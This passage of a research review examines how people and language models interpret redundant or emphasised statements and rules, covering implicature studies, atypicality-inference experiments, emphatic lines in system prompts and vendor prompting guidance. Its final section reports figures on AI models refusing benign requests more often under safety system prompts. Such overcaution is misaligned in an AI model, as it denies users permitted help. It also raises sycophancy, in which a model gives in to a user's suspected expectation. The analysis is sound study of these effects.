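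They tried to correct the fault by telling models to avoid meanings that the situation merely allows, to interpret speakers charitably, or to work through the question, the evidence and the speaker's intention in turn. On the full set, GPT-5 Nano rose from 41% to as much as 73%, with the step-by-step version helping most, but the larger models hardly changed. *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning* (2026) reports similarly mixed results for a procedure in which a model identifies which of Grice's maxims a speaker has broken and then generates possible explanations. Overall, this matched human judgements better than asking for the answer directly, but it didn't improve the match for GPT-4o. Versions based on everyday assumptions about speakers did about as well as those based on Grice's maxims. So explicit reasoning about the speaker needn't follow Grice's scheme to help, and a large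 model may do equally well without spelling the reasoning out.

### Odd wording and disagreement among readers

A repeated or stressed rule is longer or more forceful than it needs to be, so a hint read into it is close to the implicatures that Grice grouped under Manner. *Understanding Conversational Implicatures in Humans and LLMs* (Kang, 2026), a small study presented at a student workshop, tested some of these. In one item, a speaker says that Carolyn "had the ability to paint the board", a roundabout phrase meant to suggest that she could have painted it but didn't. Across 36 items of several kinds, 20 people averaged 92.1%, GPT-4o-mini scored 86.1% and Gemini-flash-1.5 scored 80.6%. Both models got every item on numbers and "some" right, and did worst on sentences like the one about Carolyn.

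With 36 items, one answer changes a score by nearly three percentage points, so the ranking of the two models means little. The prompt also defined implicature and stated that speakers convey hidden meanings, which is more help than a model gets with a real reminder. Two older models without instruction tuning scored 44.4% and 55.6%, but Kang scored them by the probabilities they assigned to each interpretation instead of by their written answers. Their low scores therefore can't be attributed to the lack of tuning.

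Kang points out another weakness in the item about Carolyn. A reader could reasonably conclude that she was able to paint the board and that nobody knows whether she did, but neither of the two answer choices allows for this. In *Conversational Implicatures through the Lens of LLMs*, Lombardi and Lenci (2026) object more generally that many studies compare models with a single "correct" reading, even though people vary a great deal in how they interpret implicatures. They built a set of items covering eight types of implicature to compare how models and people interpret them, without treating every departure from one answer as an error.

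The objection is especially important for reminders. Even in *DRInQ*, where each situation was designed to settle the meaning, for about a fifth of the items fewer than four out of five people agreed. The reminder about mistakes, which has several possible readings, would probably have fallen short too. Benchmarks that keep only the clear cases leave out ambiguous remarks, where the habit of reading hints would do most harm, so a high score doesn't mean that a model handles such remarks sensibly.

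### When speaker and listener know different things

In the tests so far, the model reads about a conversation between other people. *Flout at Your Own Risk* (VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2026) had models take part in one. Three "directors" each saw one side of a toy-block structure and instructed a "builder", who normally saw none of these views. Language models played all four roles for 20 turns. The builders were GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-mini, and some of the directors were a smaller open model, Qwen3.5-9B.

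The researchers define a fully usable instruction as one that is true to what the director sees, adds something the board doesn't already show, and lets the builder recover exactly what the director means. From this they predict how violations of Grice's maxims will affect the builder's moves. A false or irrelevant instruction should lead to a failed move, while a padded, incomplete or unclear one should lead to a legal move that uses the wrong block or puts the right block in the wrong place. They report that the maxims predict different kinds of failure, and that the models cooperate to some extent but struggle when each has only part of the information. Prompting the builder to think about what the directors meant was one of the things that could help.

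The models had difficulty communicating even when they could all see all three views. In that condition, the builder still had to work from the directors' instructions. With GPT-5.4-mini, the structures became 16 percentage points more complete over the game, while a single builder with the same views and no directors added 63.5 points. Some of that difference is unrelated to language, because the single builder also received three suitable moves to choose from at each turn.

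Under this definition, an instruction that only repeats what the board already shows is irrelevant. Grice's listener would ask why the director bothered to say it, and might conclude that the builder was about to disturb something already right. The definition covers only an instruction's content, not what a listener might infer from the director's decision to give it, so these results can't show whether a model would take repetition as a warning.

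### What users leave unsaid

People increasingly rely on chatbots to infer what a prompt leaves out. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How to Do Things with Prompts*, compared 1,000 English prompts to ChatGPT from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, all from conversations that users had shared publicly. Among prompts that asked for a task, the share that left the requested action unstated rose from 37.1% to 52.0%. For example, a user might paste in an essay with the words "below is my essay" and expect comments, or write "to English" and expect a translation. Some of this increase reflects longer conversations, in which a user can just write "continue", but the share also rose among opening prompts, from 32.4% to 44.6%.

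Šekrst and Karlić take this as a sign that users have come to treat the model as competent at interpreting implied meaning. That is plausible, but the study can't show that anyone changed their habits. ChatGPT had many more users in 2025, so the later conversations may have come from different people. Shared conversations may also differ from private ones. Two language models did the first round of labelling. The authors then checked and corrected the labels, without measuring how often they agreed with one another.

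*Implicature in Interaction* (2025) divides the implied meanings common in conversations with language models into indirect requests for information, indirect requests for guidance or action, and expressions of feeling. In most of these cases the model has to infer what the user wants it to do, and an assistant that couldn't do this would be tiresome to use. Guessing which answer the user hopes for is a different inference, though rewarding a model for inferring the task could conceivably encourage it to guess the hoped-for answer too.

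The trend may also affect how much a redundant rule conveys. If people usually leave out what the model can work out for itself, a rule they do write is more likely to have a reason behind it. One user in the corpus praised a reply and then added, "One reminder: please do not transition to future topics," which could easily be a response to something the model had done earlier. But Šekrst and Karlić found the opposite trend in a preliminary sample of prompts from an online community that discusses prompting techniques. Professional users also tend to write long, detailed instructions, so a redundant rule from one of them is much weaker evidence of a particular worry.

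### Interpreting a remark and acting on it

*The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* opens with a user asking text-davinci-002, "Have you seen my phone?" The model replies, "Yes, I have seen your phone," which is grammatical but doesn't help someone looking for a phone. When asked to interpret yes-or-no exchanges, the same model chose the right meaning in about 71% of them without examples and 80% with five. The phone exchange is only one anecdote, but it illustrates how a model can often identify an implied meaning when asked for it and still ignore one in conversation.

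A test question shows the model that there is something to interpret and usually lists the possible meanings. But when a user writes "Remember, you must point out every mistake," nobody asks the assistant what the user meant. The model would have to infer unprompted that the user suspects a mistake, while its apparent task is to check some arithmetic. Arai and Ren accept that choosing from a list only approximates the ability to respond well. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues suggest having models continue a conversation and checking whether the continuation fits what the speakers implied, but they didn't do this because people would have to judge a large number of replies.

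Conversely, a reminder might make a model more likely to call 17 × 6 = 102 wrong even though, if asked, it would say that the user was only being careful. The salience account allows for this. Skill at interpretation also doesn't determine whether a model that recognises the user's suspicion will give in to it, which is a question of sycophancy.

Of these studies, the block-building game comes closest to testing action, because the builder has to act on what the directors say. But its only task is to follow the directors, so correctly guessing what they want leads to a good move. The assistant checking 17 × 6 has a correct answer to give whatever the user expects, and correctly guessing what the user expects could make its reply worse.

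## What people and models make of redundant statements

"She ate there!" is an odd remark about a woman who has just left a restaurant, because the listener would have assumed that she ate. The user's reminder about mistakes is odd in the same way, since the assistant would have pointed out a mistake anyway. Experiments with such remarks provide evidence about the first three steps of the chain, in which a listener notices that something is redundant, looks for the speaker's reason and draws a conclusion from it. They don't test the fourth step, because the listener only answers questions about a story.

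### John and the cashier

Kravtchenko and Demberg wrote 24 short stories about everyday activities. In one, John, who often goes to the grocery store, comes home with groceries and chats with his roommate Susan. She then tells their roommate Peter, "John just came back from the grocery store. He paid the cashier!" Readers used a slider from 0 ("never") to 100 ("always") to rate how often they thought John usually pays when he shops. The restaurant remark comes from another story, about a journalist called Mary.

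A comparison group read versions that stopped before the remark and rated the habitual events at 85.79 on average. The average among people who read the remark was 72.37. Many of them had apparently drawn the atypicality inference, which in John's case is that he doesn't usually pay.

Two controls make other explanations less likely. In one, the story began by saying that John is usually broke and often doesn't pay, so the remark was news. The average rating was 48 without the remark and 45.71 with it, a difference too small to count as an effect. In the other, Susan said "He got some apples!", which nobody would have taken for granted. Readers' estimates of how often John buys apples barely changed, from 40.80 to 42.47. So neither the exclamation mark nor the mere mention of an event lowered the ratings, which fell only when the remark was redundant.

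Kravtchenko and Demberg had to choose activities that people nearly always do but could leave out. Nobody can play tennis without a racket, so a remark that John used one couldn't lead readers to conclude that he usually plays without one. A reminder of a rule that an assistant couldn't break would have the same problem. The inference also grew gradually stronger as the activities became more predictable, with no clear boundary at which a remark became redundant.

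### What emphasis adds

Grice held that most conversational implicatures depend on what a speaker says and survive a change of wording. If atypicality inferences work like this, "He paid the cashier" should have the same effect with or without an exclamation mark. To find out, Kravtchenko and Demberg ran two more versions of the experiment alongside the first, each with 700 new participants. These are the average ratings without and with the remark, for characters with ordinary habits:

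| Form of the remark | Habitual event, such as paying | Less predictable event, such as buying apples |
|---|---|---|
| "He paid the cashier!" | 85.79 → 72.37 | 40.80 → 42.47 |
| "Oh yeah, and he paid the cashier." | 84.71 → 73.84 | 40.30 → 43.22 |
| "He paid the cashier." | 85.59 → 80.30 | 41.08 → 46.46 |

With a full stop, the fall was about five points. This was statistically significant but reliably smaller than the falls of 13 and 11 points in the emphasised versions, which did not differ reliably from each other. "Oh yeah, and" is a useful comparison because it suggests that Susan made a point of mentioning the payment, without the surprise that an exclamation mark can express. Without such a signal, readers may put the remark down to clumsy speech, or assume that it leads up to something more interesting, as in "He paid the cashier. Then he noticed it was his classmate."

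The inference about apples is much simpler. Someone who hears that John bought apples has some evidence that he buys them at least occasionally, and can raise their estimate of how often he does so without considering why Susan mentioned it. This raises ratings, whereas the atypicality inference lowers them. It may have partly offset the drop in ratings for paying, though a rating that starts in the eighties has little room to rise.

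A more recent experiment generally found this upward effect when the redundant statement was plain. Chi and colleagues recruited 575 people in the United States and used 450 sets of events in very short dialogues. In one dialogue, a character says "Anahita thanked her boss" and then adds nothing, "She meant it", or "And hey, guess what, she meant it!" The readers judged how likely Anahita is to mean it when she thanks her boss. The plain "She meant it" generally made this seem more likely, while the version with "guess what" made it seem less likely, which is the atypicality inference again.

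This conflicts with the five-point fall in the older experiment. Chi and colleagues suggest that the older experiment's longer stories, which describe what the characters usually do, may have prompted readers to think about habits. The choice of events could also have contributed. Chi and colleagues counted an event as typical if at least two out of three people called it likely, whereas the habitual events in the older stories had an average rating of 87.8 out of 100 in a preliminary check. Inferences in the older experiment were weaker for less predictable events, so the newer set may have contained fewer remarks that struck readers as pointless.

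Either way, a redundant sentence without emphasis is at best a weak hint to a human reader. "You must point out every mistake" would therefore probably raise much less suspicion than "Oh, and remember, you must point out every mistake!" Neither experiment tested capitals or words such as "critical", and Chi and colleagues tried only one emphatic phrase, so we can't assume that every way of stressing a rule works equally well.

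Chi and colleagues also found stronger inferences when the conclusion reflected badly on someone. The conclusion that Anahita doesn't usually mean her thanks, for example, implies that she is insincere, and people often prefer to hint at criticism like that. A reminder can easily imply a criticism too, that the assistant tends to miss mistakes.

### How readers explained their ratings

In *What inferences do people actually make upon encountering informationally redundant utterances?*, Ryzhova, Mayn and Demberg (2023) had people explain each rating in writing, because a rating alone doesn't show why a reader chose it. They used the 24 stories with exclamation marks. Over two sessions at least two weeks apart, 193 people each read six stories with the redundant remark and six without it. The ratings again fell, from 85.71 to 72.63. Two annotators who couldn't see the ratings then sorted the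 explanations.

Readers made an atypicality inference in about 46% of the explanations for stories with the remark. One wrote that since David had mentioned Mary eating, "it sounds like she doesn't always eat at restaurants", and suggested that she sometimes only interviews people there. In about 39%, readers made no such inference and typically wrote that people go to restaurants to eat. In another 6%, they considered the unusual explanation but rejected it, for example because Mary would be too tired after her interviews to go out just for a drink. The remaining explanations were unclear or expressed uncertainty.

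Few readers seem to have become slightly less sure that Mary eats, so the average rating of 72.63 is misleading. Ratings averaged 51.84 when readers made the inference, 93.82 when they didn't, and 95.46 when they considered and rejected it. A reader who went through most of the reasoning could therefore give the same rating as one who never noticed anything odd. Similarly, an assistant given a reminder might consider whether the user suspects a mistake, dismiss the idea and answer "yes", and its answer would look the same as one from an assistant that had inferred nothing.

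Individuals were also fairly consistent from story to story. Ryzhova and colleagues classed 80 people as pragmatic, because they made the inference in at least four of their six stories, and 51 as literal, because they declined it in at least four. The remark lowered the average rating by 34 points among the pragmatic readers but made no difference among the literal ones. People who did better on tests of reasoning were more likely to make the inference, perhaps because they found it easier to think of a situation in which the remark would be worth making. However, people gave their explanations after their ratings, so they may have thought of some of those reasons only when they had to give one.

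Whether readers can think of such a situation also seems to depend on the story. Liu and Demberg report that the share of readers who made the inference ranged from 15% to 71% across stories. When they collected possible explanations from people and a language model, several stories produced fewer than five distinct ones. These seem to include the two stories with the lowest rates, about visiting an exhibit and about baking. If reminders work similarly, a rule would be a stronger hint when it is easy to imagine what might have prompted it. "Point out every mistake" is an easy case because a mistake is an obvious thing to worry about, while a redundant instruction to write in complete sentences is much harder to connect with any particular answer.

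People's responses vary too much to give a single standard for judging a model. A model that never made the inference would differ from the average reader but resemble the 51 who read literally.

### The same stories given to language models

For *Large language models fail to derive atypicality inferences in a human-like manner* (2024), Kurch, Ryzhova and Demberg gave the 24 stories to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B, a small open model. Each model answered with a percentage and a short explanation. In early tests, the models often refused to answer for lack of information, so the final prompt told them to speculate from common knowledge of human behaviour. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also answered each question again in the role of a person who knew the characters, but this made no significant difference.

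None of the models significantly lowered its ratings after the redundant remark. GPT-3.5's average rose from 94.40 to 97.04 and Llama 3's from 87.8 to 94.5, but neither change was significant. When Kurch and colleagues used a seven-point scale instead of percentages, the remark significantly raised GPT-4's ratings from 6.58 to 6.75 and Llama 3's from 5.62 to 6.32. These changes were in the opposite direction from the remark's effect on people.

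The models' explanations suggest why. Only 4% to 8% contained an atypicality inference. More often, the models treated the remark as confirmation of the habit. According to one explanation, "Mary ate there!" suggests that she usually eats when she goes to a restaurant after her interviews. GPT-3.5 gave this kind of explanation in about 49% of cases, GPT-4 in 42% and Llama 3 in 29%. These figures are approximate, because the published shares for each model add up to more than 100%, but the contrast with people is clear. Kurch and colleagues had to add a category for these explanations, which the annotators of the human responses hadn't needed.

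People sometimes treat a redundant remark as confirmation. Readers in Chi and colleagues' study moved toward that interpretation when the remark had no emphasis. The older models were unusual because they did so even when the remark had an exclamation mark, which is when people most often take it as a sign that something is out of the ordinary.

When a story described Mary as someone who doesn't like eating out, GPT-4's average estimate of such habits dropped to about 36 even before the remark, and the other two models also lowered theirs. All three revised their beliefs about a character when the story stated outright that she was unusual, but not when the only clue was that someone had mentioned an ordinary event.

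### Worked examples and copying

Kurch and colleagues then put two worked examples in each prompt, each with a story containing a redundant remark, a lowered rating and an explanation that stated the atypicality inference. With these examples, GPT-4 gave an average rating of 96.2 without the remark and 84.1 with it. About 66% of its explanations contained the inference, a larger share than in the human data.

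A check replaced the redundant remark with an unrelated one, "She got to see their kitchen!", which gives no reason to doubt that Mary usually eats at restaurants. GPT-4's rating for eating stayed at 95.0. GPT-3.5 failed the check because its rating, which fell from 96.5 to 89.4 after the redundant remark, fell further, to 84.0, after the unrelated one. Llama 3's rating fell significantly only after the unrelated remark. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 had apparently learned from the examples to give lower numbers, without learning when a lower number made sense.

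Even GPT-4's success depended on the prompt. In another version, one example contained a redundant remark and the other an unrelated one, so GPT-4 had to work out which example applied to each new story. Its averages, 91.9 after a redundant remark and 94.8 after an unrelated one, did not differ significantly, and only eight explanations contained the inference. A smaller effect isn't surprising, because this prompt demonstrated the inference once instead of twice, but a model that had understood the principle should still have been able to tell the two kinds of remark apart.

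Kurch and colleagues also wrote deliberately contradictory examples that gave a rating of 100% but explained that the event was unusual for the character. When the explanation only described the event as unusual, GPT-4 reproduced the contradiction most of the time. When the explanation described the normal habit and how the remark implied an exception to it, GPT-4 followed the example in fewer than half of the cases. In the others, it wrote that the event was not unusual and often gave the remark a different purpose. Kurch and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 had partly copied the form of the examples and was not treating redundancy as a problem that needed an explanation.

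### Where the inference breaks down

To find out where the models went wrong, Kurch and colleagues asked about each part of the inference separately. They asked whether the dialogue contained a redundancy, whether redundancy is a bad way to communicate, why the speaker had included it, and what the character might do instead of the usual thing. The table gives the number of stories, out of 24, in which each model succeeded:

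| Task | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the redundancy when asked whether there is one | 18 | Did not succeed | 14 |
| Find it when told that there is one | 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Suggest that the event is unusual, when told which remark is redundant and that it must be new or relevant | 20 | 11 | 2 |
| Suggest what the person does instead, when told that the event is unusual | 13 | 14 | Nearly all |

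GPT-4's output clearly reflected the fact that people normally eat in restaurants, and it could identify "She ate there!" as redundant. With enough guidance, it could also explain why someone might say it, though often vaguely, for example by suggesting that the person sometimes forgets. Llama 3 was good at inventing alternatives but rarely suggested that the event was unusual, even when the remark that needed explaining had been identified. It usually looked for a reason in the conversation instead.

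The question about communication was the hardest to assess. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to answer that redundancy can be a problem but is sometimes fine, for instance for emphasis. Llama 3 mostly called redundancy unacceptable, yet it had raised its ratings after the redundant remarks, so stating a norm against redundancy evidently doesn't mean a model will react when someone breaks it.

Kurch and colleagues place the failure between recognising a redundancy and treating it as something that needs a reason. Their evidence is only suggestive, because their questions gave away much of the answer. Asking why Mary eating could be new or relevant already implies that there is a reason to look for. Still, the results suggest that the older models would have stopped at the second step of the chain. If asked, GPT-4 might well have agreed that the reminder to point out mistakes was unnecessary, without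 treating this as a reason to check 17 × 6.

### Preferring answers without redundancy

Another test of the first step is whether a model assigns a lower probability to redundant text. Askari, Zarrieß and colleagues (2025), in *Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?*, adapted a test for children in which one of two puppets gives a silly answer. Asked "Who is your best friend?", one puppet replies, "My best friend is John. He goes to my school," and the other, "My best friend is Peter. He wears clothes." Practically everyone wears clothes, so that remark is redundant. The researchers extended the test to 2,250 dialogues covering several maxims and counted a model as right if it gave the better answer a higher probability.

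They were mainly interested in BabyLMs, models trained on roughly as much text as a child might encounter. The results for avoiding redundant information were:

| Model or group | Training text | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Four BabyLMs, average | Under 10 million tokens (words or parts of words) | 47% |
| Four BabyLMs, average | Under 100 million tokens | 59% |
| OLMo-1B | 3 trillion tokens | 83% |
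| Children aged six to seven | – | 78% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the models trained on the smallest set learned nothing measurable about redundancy. OLMo-1B did slightly better than the children, but the comparison is rough because only eight children took the original test, with five items for each maxim. The children's task was also harder in one respect, since they had to say which puppet had answered oddly.

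OLMo-1B is a small model by current standards, so a tendency to prefer informative answers may well be common in larger ones. But the score doesn't show that OLMo-1B detected a breach of a conversational rule. "He goes to my school" may simply be a more common way to describe a friend than "He wears clothes", and a model that had learned which phrases often occur together would choose correctly. Askari and colleagues acknowledge that word frequencies can influence this kind of score. A person who heard about Peter's clothes might also start to wonder what his other friends wear, but the test measures only which answer a model prefers, not whether it makes that kind of inference.

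### Newer models

GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B are several generations old. Chi and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Olmo 3, as well as Llama 3.1. They used short dialogues instead of the original stories, but included the events from those stories among other material, so the study isn't an exact repetition. They compared two sizes of each model and up to three methods: measuring the probabilities a model gives to different statements, asking for a direct answer, and having the model reason before it answers. This gave 28 combinations.

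The researchers tested whether models, like people, would judge a typical event less typical of the person, and an unusual event more typical, when it followed "And hey, guess what". Only six of the 28 combinations showed both effects reliably, and four of these involved larger models that reasoned before answering. Most of the larger models that made atypicality inferences made more of them when the conclusion was unflattering, as people did.

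At least some recent models can therefore respond to an emphatic redundant remark roughly as people do, without worked examples. Reasoning before answering seems to help, plausibly because the reasoning can cover why the speaker mentioned something so obvious. But most combinations failed, and a reliable effect on ratings doesn't show that a model consistently makes the inference.

Some of the failures may have come from misjudging which events are typical. To find "She meant it" redundant, a model must first expect that people who thank their boss usually mean it, and most of the models often disagreed with people about such expectations. Their answers also changed easily. When the researchers put the same question in a dialogue that didn't mention the event, only GPT-5.4 with reasoning gave matching answers more than 80% of the time for both typical and unusual events. Kurch and colleagues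 had found the relevant knowledge in older models, but their stories involve very familiar activities such as shopping and eating out, while the newer material covers finer distinctions.

### Doubt or confirmation

The human and model explanations suggest two ways to read a redundant rule. On the doubt reading, which corresponds to the atypicality inference, the user mentions the rule because something that the assistant would normally take for granted may not hold. On the confirmation reading, the user mentions the rule because it applies, as usual, and matters to them. These readings make different predictions:

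| Situation | Doubt reading | Confirmation reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Point out every mistake", with a correct sum | The assistant hesitates, or calls the sum wrong | "Yes, it's right" |
| The same rule, with an incorrect sum | It points out the mistake | It points out the mistake |
| "Keep your answers short" | It concludes that earlier answers were too long, and shortens the next one | It shortens the next answer because brevity matters to the user |
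| A rule that the assistant would not have followed unprompted | Little effect beyond following the rule, because there is nothing odd to explain | The rule seems just as important |

The two readings often lead to the same behaviour. If a user repeats "Keep your answers short" and the answers become shorter, either reading could explain the change, and neither requires the assistant to guess a particular expected answer. The case of the correct sum is much more informative, because only the doubt reading gives the assistant a reason to change its verdict. Even a changed verdict isn't conclusive, because on the salience account the rule could produce a wrong verdict without any inferred doubt.

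For 17 × 6, the doubt reading also requires the listener to go from doubting the assistant's record to suspecting this particular calculation. Neither the human nor the model experiments tested whether listeners do this, since the questions were always about what usually happens.

Confirmation is the simpler reading, and a model could arrive at it without considering the speaker. In the original stories, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also gave higher ratings to unusual events after someone mentioned them. GPT-4's average estimate for events such as seeing the restaurant's kitchen rose from about 34 to 44. A model that had only learned to treat whatever a text mentions as more likely would raise its ratings for both usual and unusual events. Llama 3 doesn't fit this pattern because its estimate for unusual events fell.

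If older models handled rules as they handled stories, repeating a rule would have made them follow it more firmly and would rarely have made them suspect that a particular answer was expected. It is more plausible that newer models that reason before answering would take a redundant statement as a reason for doubt, but they have done so only with an emphatic phrase and only in some cases.

### From stories to instructions

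Applying these findings to a user's reminder requires several assumptions. In the experiments, the reader overhears a remark that one character makes to another. Kravtchenko and Demberg avoid calling the reader's conclusion an implicature because the reader can't be sure that Susan intended Peter to infer anything about John. A user's reminder is addressed to the assistant, which may make the user's intention harder to ignore. Kravtchenko and Demberg also suggest that their readers may have put little effort into odd sentences because the task was artificial and they had nobody to talk to. If so, the experiments could underestimate how readily a listener draws such conclusions in a real conversation.

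However, the characters in the stories know one another, so Susan presumably knows how John shops and would have no reason to mention an ordinary payment. A user often knows much less about the assistant, so a reminder may have no hidden reason.

The assistant also has to judge what is normal for itself. Most adults know what happens in a restaurant, and the texts models learn from describe it many times. A model's own habits are less familiar, especially if later training has changed them. GPT-4 missed redundancies in six of the 24 stories even when asked directly whether there were any. It could well be harder for a model to recognise that a rule describes something it already does than to recognise that people normally eat in restaurants.

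"She ate there!" reports an event, while "Point out every mistake" asks for an action. A report can be false, and it adds to what the listener knows about Mary even if nobody considers why the speaker made it. A rule, taken literally, gives the assistant no information about the sum. This makes the reminder a cleaner case in one respect, because it reports no event from which the assistant could learn directly that mistakes are more or less common.

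The remarks in these experiments are redundant because people can infer them from knowledge of the world, and each appears only once. Kravtchenko and Demberg excluded remarks that repeat something already stated. A user who writes the same rule three times creates both kinds of redundancy. The assistant needs information about its own habits to identify the first copy as unnecessary, but it can identify the other two as repetitions by comparing them with the earlier text.

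## What repeating or stressing a rule does to a model's behaviour

Studies of actual prompts measure what models do after they read a rule, so they provide evidence about the fourth step of the chain, in which the reply changes, but a changed reply alone doesn't show why it changed. A model may follow a stressed rule more strictly because the wording is stronger, without inferring anything about the writer's reasons. A rule that isn't redundant will also change the model's behaviour, because it contains information the model didn't have.

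### Stressed rules in commercial prompts

Companies that build products on language models often stress their rules. Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, searched 407 system prompts from 62 companies for markers such as CRITICAL, NEVER and MUST NOT. They found 4,725 emphatic lines, about twelve per prompt. Of these, 639 were about using tools, 478 about editing files and code safety, 468 about formatting, and only 56 about harmful content. Another 229 were about accuracy, the category closest to a rule about pointing out mistakes.

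These figures are rough because most of the prompts are leaked or reconstructed texts that nobody can check against the originals, some are near-duplicates, and a keyword search will miss some rules and miscount others. But using only published prompts would be misleading. Patsakis and colleagues compared Anthropic's published prompt with a leaked one for each of five Claude models, and the leaked versions were on average more than six times as long, mostly because of extra instructions about tools.

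A rule in capitals is often one of several in the same prompt, so a careful reader should treat it as boilerplate and infer almost nothing from it about 17 × 6. The study didn't test whether models treat it as boilerplate, or count how many of the rules were redundant.

### Rules that models apply too widely

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warns developers that forceful rules can now have too much effect. Many developers wrote such rules because older models often failed to use a tool (a program the model can call, such as web search) when they needed it. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to the system prompt than earlier models, so the same rules may make them use the tool too often. Anthropic suggests replacing "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." with "Use this tool when...".

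It gives a similar warning about telling Claude Opus 4.6 to use a tool "if in doubt". Its predecessors needed this instruction, but Opus 4.6 is likely to use tools appropriately without it. Because there is nearly always a little doubt, a model that follows the instruction literally will use the tool even when the doubt is trivial. It can do this without guessing what the developer expects in this particular case.

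One of Anthropic's sample prompts for getting flowing paragraphs includes "DO NOT" and "NEVER" in capitals. Claude Fable 5.1 already uses less formatting than earlier models, and Anthropic cautions that the prompt can stop it from using structure that the content needs. This is a clearer case of a redundant rule with a side effect. The model may read the rule as a sign that the developer finds its usual formatting excessive, or it may simply follow the strict wording.

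Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (July 2026) reports that the company cut more than 80% of the system prompt in Claude Code, its programming assistant, for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. It found no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Some of the deleted text repeated instructions on how to use a tool that were also in the tool's own description. Earlier models had sometimes needed the repetition. The company also replaced strict rules about code comments with an instruction to match the surrounding code.

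The report doesn't isolate the effect of repetition, because Anthropic changed many things at once and moved some instructions into files that the model loads when needed. A stable score also doesn't mean that the deleted rules had no effect, because a coding evaluation may not detect needless searches if the assistant still produces working code.

Both documents are Anthropic's reports on its own products, and neither is a published experiment. Neither includes figures for how many prompts Anthropic tested or how often models overused a tool. They are still useful evidence because the company can observe its models in a wide range of uses, but they can't show how large the effect is or what causes it.

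OpenAI's *Model guidance* gives similar advice for GPT-5.5 but describes the model differently, as one that reads prompts literally and thoroughly. It tells developers to start with the smallest prompt that does the job and to keep words like "ALWAYS" and "NEVER" for rules without exceptions, such as safety rules. The detailed instructions in older prompts can add noise or make answers mechanical. The guidance also recommends leaving out the current date, because the model already has it.

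A literal reader and one who looks for hints would both overuse a tool if told they MUST use it. Reports of overused tools therefore can't show which reader a model resembles, but its response to a reminder placed beside a correct sum might.

### Stress that settles a conflict

Anthropic found that a single request to Claude Code could contain both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments", because different people had written different parts of the prompt. When instructions conflict, stressing one of them can help the model choose which to follow.

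Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Control Illusion* with 100 writing tasks and six pairs of incompatible rules. For example, a model had to write a blog post about a trip to Japan, with one rule requiring at least ten sentences and the other fewer than five. They gave each rule in a pair priority in turn, which made 1,200 prompts in total. The six models they tested date from 2024.

In the basic version, the priority rule was in the system prompt and the other rule was in the user message. GPT-4o followed only the priority rule in 47.0% of its responses. Introducing that rule with "You must always follow this constraint" raised the figure to 63.8%. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it rose from 20.3% to 32.6%. Stress helped GPT-4o less when the task and both rules were written in long, elaborate prose (35.8% to 40.7%), and it made hardly any difference to the small model Qwen 2.5 7B with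 either kind of prompt.

Geng and colleagues also tried putting both rules in the user message and using the system prompt to say which one to follow. GPT-4o followed the right rule 36.6% of the time when the system prompt referred to "the first constraint provided". That rose to 71.4% when they labelled the rules "Constraint 1" and "Constraint 2" and told the model to follow Constraint 1. All six models improved. Since both rules had labels, the benefit probably came from making it clear which rule the system prompt meant, not from drawing extra attention to one of them.

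The models often chose the wrong rule without the stressed sentence and the labels, so neither was redundant. The user's reminder doesn't settle a conflict between rules, because an assistant can point out every mistake and still confirm a correct sum. Stress can clearly affect which of two instructions a model follows, but this doesn't imply that stressing a single instruction suggests an expected answer.

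### Safety instructions and unnecessary refusals

Safety rules are closer to redundant, because training already leads most models to decline most harmful requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports how four of the company's models behave with no system prompt and with the one they receive on its website, which includes safety instructions. A harmless response is one that doesn't help with the harm the user asked for. The benign requests are about sensitive subjects but acceptable to answer.

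| Model | Harmless responses to harmful requests, without → with system prompt | Refusals of benign requests, without → with system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% → 98.54% | 0.09% → 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.65% → 99.20% | 0.59% → 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% → 98.51% | 0.01% → 0.49% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.46% → 98.79% | 0.35% → 0.55% |

With the system prompt, Claude Opus 5 gave about 22 more harmless responses per 1,000 harmful requests and refused about four more per 1,000 benign requests. That looks like a good tradeoff, but most requests are benign, so the two effects could be closer in practice than these rates suggest. The test deliberately used sensitive requests, though, so unnecessary refusals are presumably much rarer in everyday conversations.

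The comparison has two weaknesses. The system prompt contains more than the safety instructions. Also, the figures for Claude Opus 5 without a system prompt combine runs with and without reasoning before the answer, while on the website the model always reasons first. This difference can't explain the whole pattern, because Claude Fable 5 always reasons first and its unnecessary refusals also rose.

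A safety instruction could change these rates by improving discriminability, the model's ability to tell harmful requests from benign ones, or by shifting response bias, so that the model more readily refuses anything that looks suspicious. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) argues that the shift in response bias is the larger effect. Its system prompts include vague ones, such as an instruction to be "safety-first", and explicit ones that also tell the model to carry out safe tasks like translating or summarising harmful text.

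Anthropic's figures allow a rough check. The usual measure of discriminability, d′, comes from converting the two rates to positions on a normal curve and subtracting one from the other:

d′ = z(rate of harmless responses to harmful requests) − z(rate of refusals of benign requests)

Here z is the number of standard deviations from the middle of the curve. For Claude Opus 5, d′ is about 1.79 + 3.12 = 4.9 without the system prompt and 2.18 + 2.60 = 4.8 with it. By this measure, the model became more cautious without getting better at telling the two kinds of request apart. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 improved slightly, by about 0.2. The calculation treats every harmless response as a refusal, which isn't quite right because a model can also respond safely by redirecting the user.

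The safety instructions were redundant for most harmful requests, since Claude Opus 5 already responded harmlessly to more than 96% of them without a system prompt. The instructions helped with the rest. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 scored slightly below other recent models without a system prompt mainly because its answers about illegal drugs and disordered eating occasionally gave too much practical detail. The system prompt partly corrects this.

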